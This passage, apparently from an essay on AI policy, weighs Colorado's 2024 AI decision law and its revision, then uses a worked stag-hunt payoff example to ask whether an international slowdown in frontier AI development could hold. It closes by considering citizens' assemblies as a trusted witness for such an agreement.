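The usual American cautionary example is Colorado, which in 2024 passed a broad law on AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. Critics blame the law for slowing the industry's growth and cite the technology company Palantir's decision to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. A company may have many reasons to move to Florida, so this is not strong evidence of harm. The law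 may still have been badly drafted, since a group that included the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce unanimously backed a replacement framework in March 2026.

The same episode is a partial answer to the objection, because Colorado could fix its mistake. The National Institutes of Health similarly relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA once the danger looked smaller. Legislators can make such corrections easier by giving laws passed in alarm an expiry date or a scheduled review. A later correction doesn't help a company that has already failed, or a patient who waited for a delayed treatment. But those losses have to be weighed against the harm that a law might prevent, some of which could be irreversible.

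### Whether companies and rival states will go ahead anyway

Political scientist Hélène Landemore and former Taiwanese minister Audrey Tang think the race between companies and countries is easier to stop than it looks. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), they compare it to a *stag hunt*. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, and chases a hare only for fear that someone else will do so first. The stag stands for a shared slowdown, and the hare for the temporary lead that one company or country gets by racing.

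Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 units to each company, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down while someone else races is worth nothing. A company should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all its rivals will too. If it thinks each rival has an independent 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that they all will is 64% with two rivals but only 33% with five, which is one reason a small number of actors helps. If inspections make the company 95% sure that each rival will slow down, the chance that all five will rises to 77%, and slowing down becomes the better choice.

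The argument depends on nobody preferring to race when the others slow down. A chief executive who expects the first company with superintelligence to dominate the world economy, and who doubts that it is dangerous, might value racing alone at 20 units. Assurance that the others had slowed down would then make matters worse, because it would make racing more attractive. Somebody would have to punish the company that raced. Public attention might still help by persuading such people that the danger is real, or by electing governments willing to impose the punishment.

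Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity, independent of companies and governments, to act as a witness that every side can trust. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign similarly wants to make public deliberation central to international AI governance. The American and Chinese governments seem unlikely to slow down on the word of an assembly that neither controls. The nuclear powers could detect one another's atmospheric tests with their own instruments, and the 1963 test ban treaty covered only the tests they could detect. An assembly might help governments agree on a pace, but they would still need a way to count chips and inspect data centres.
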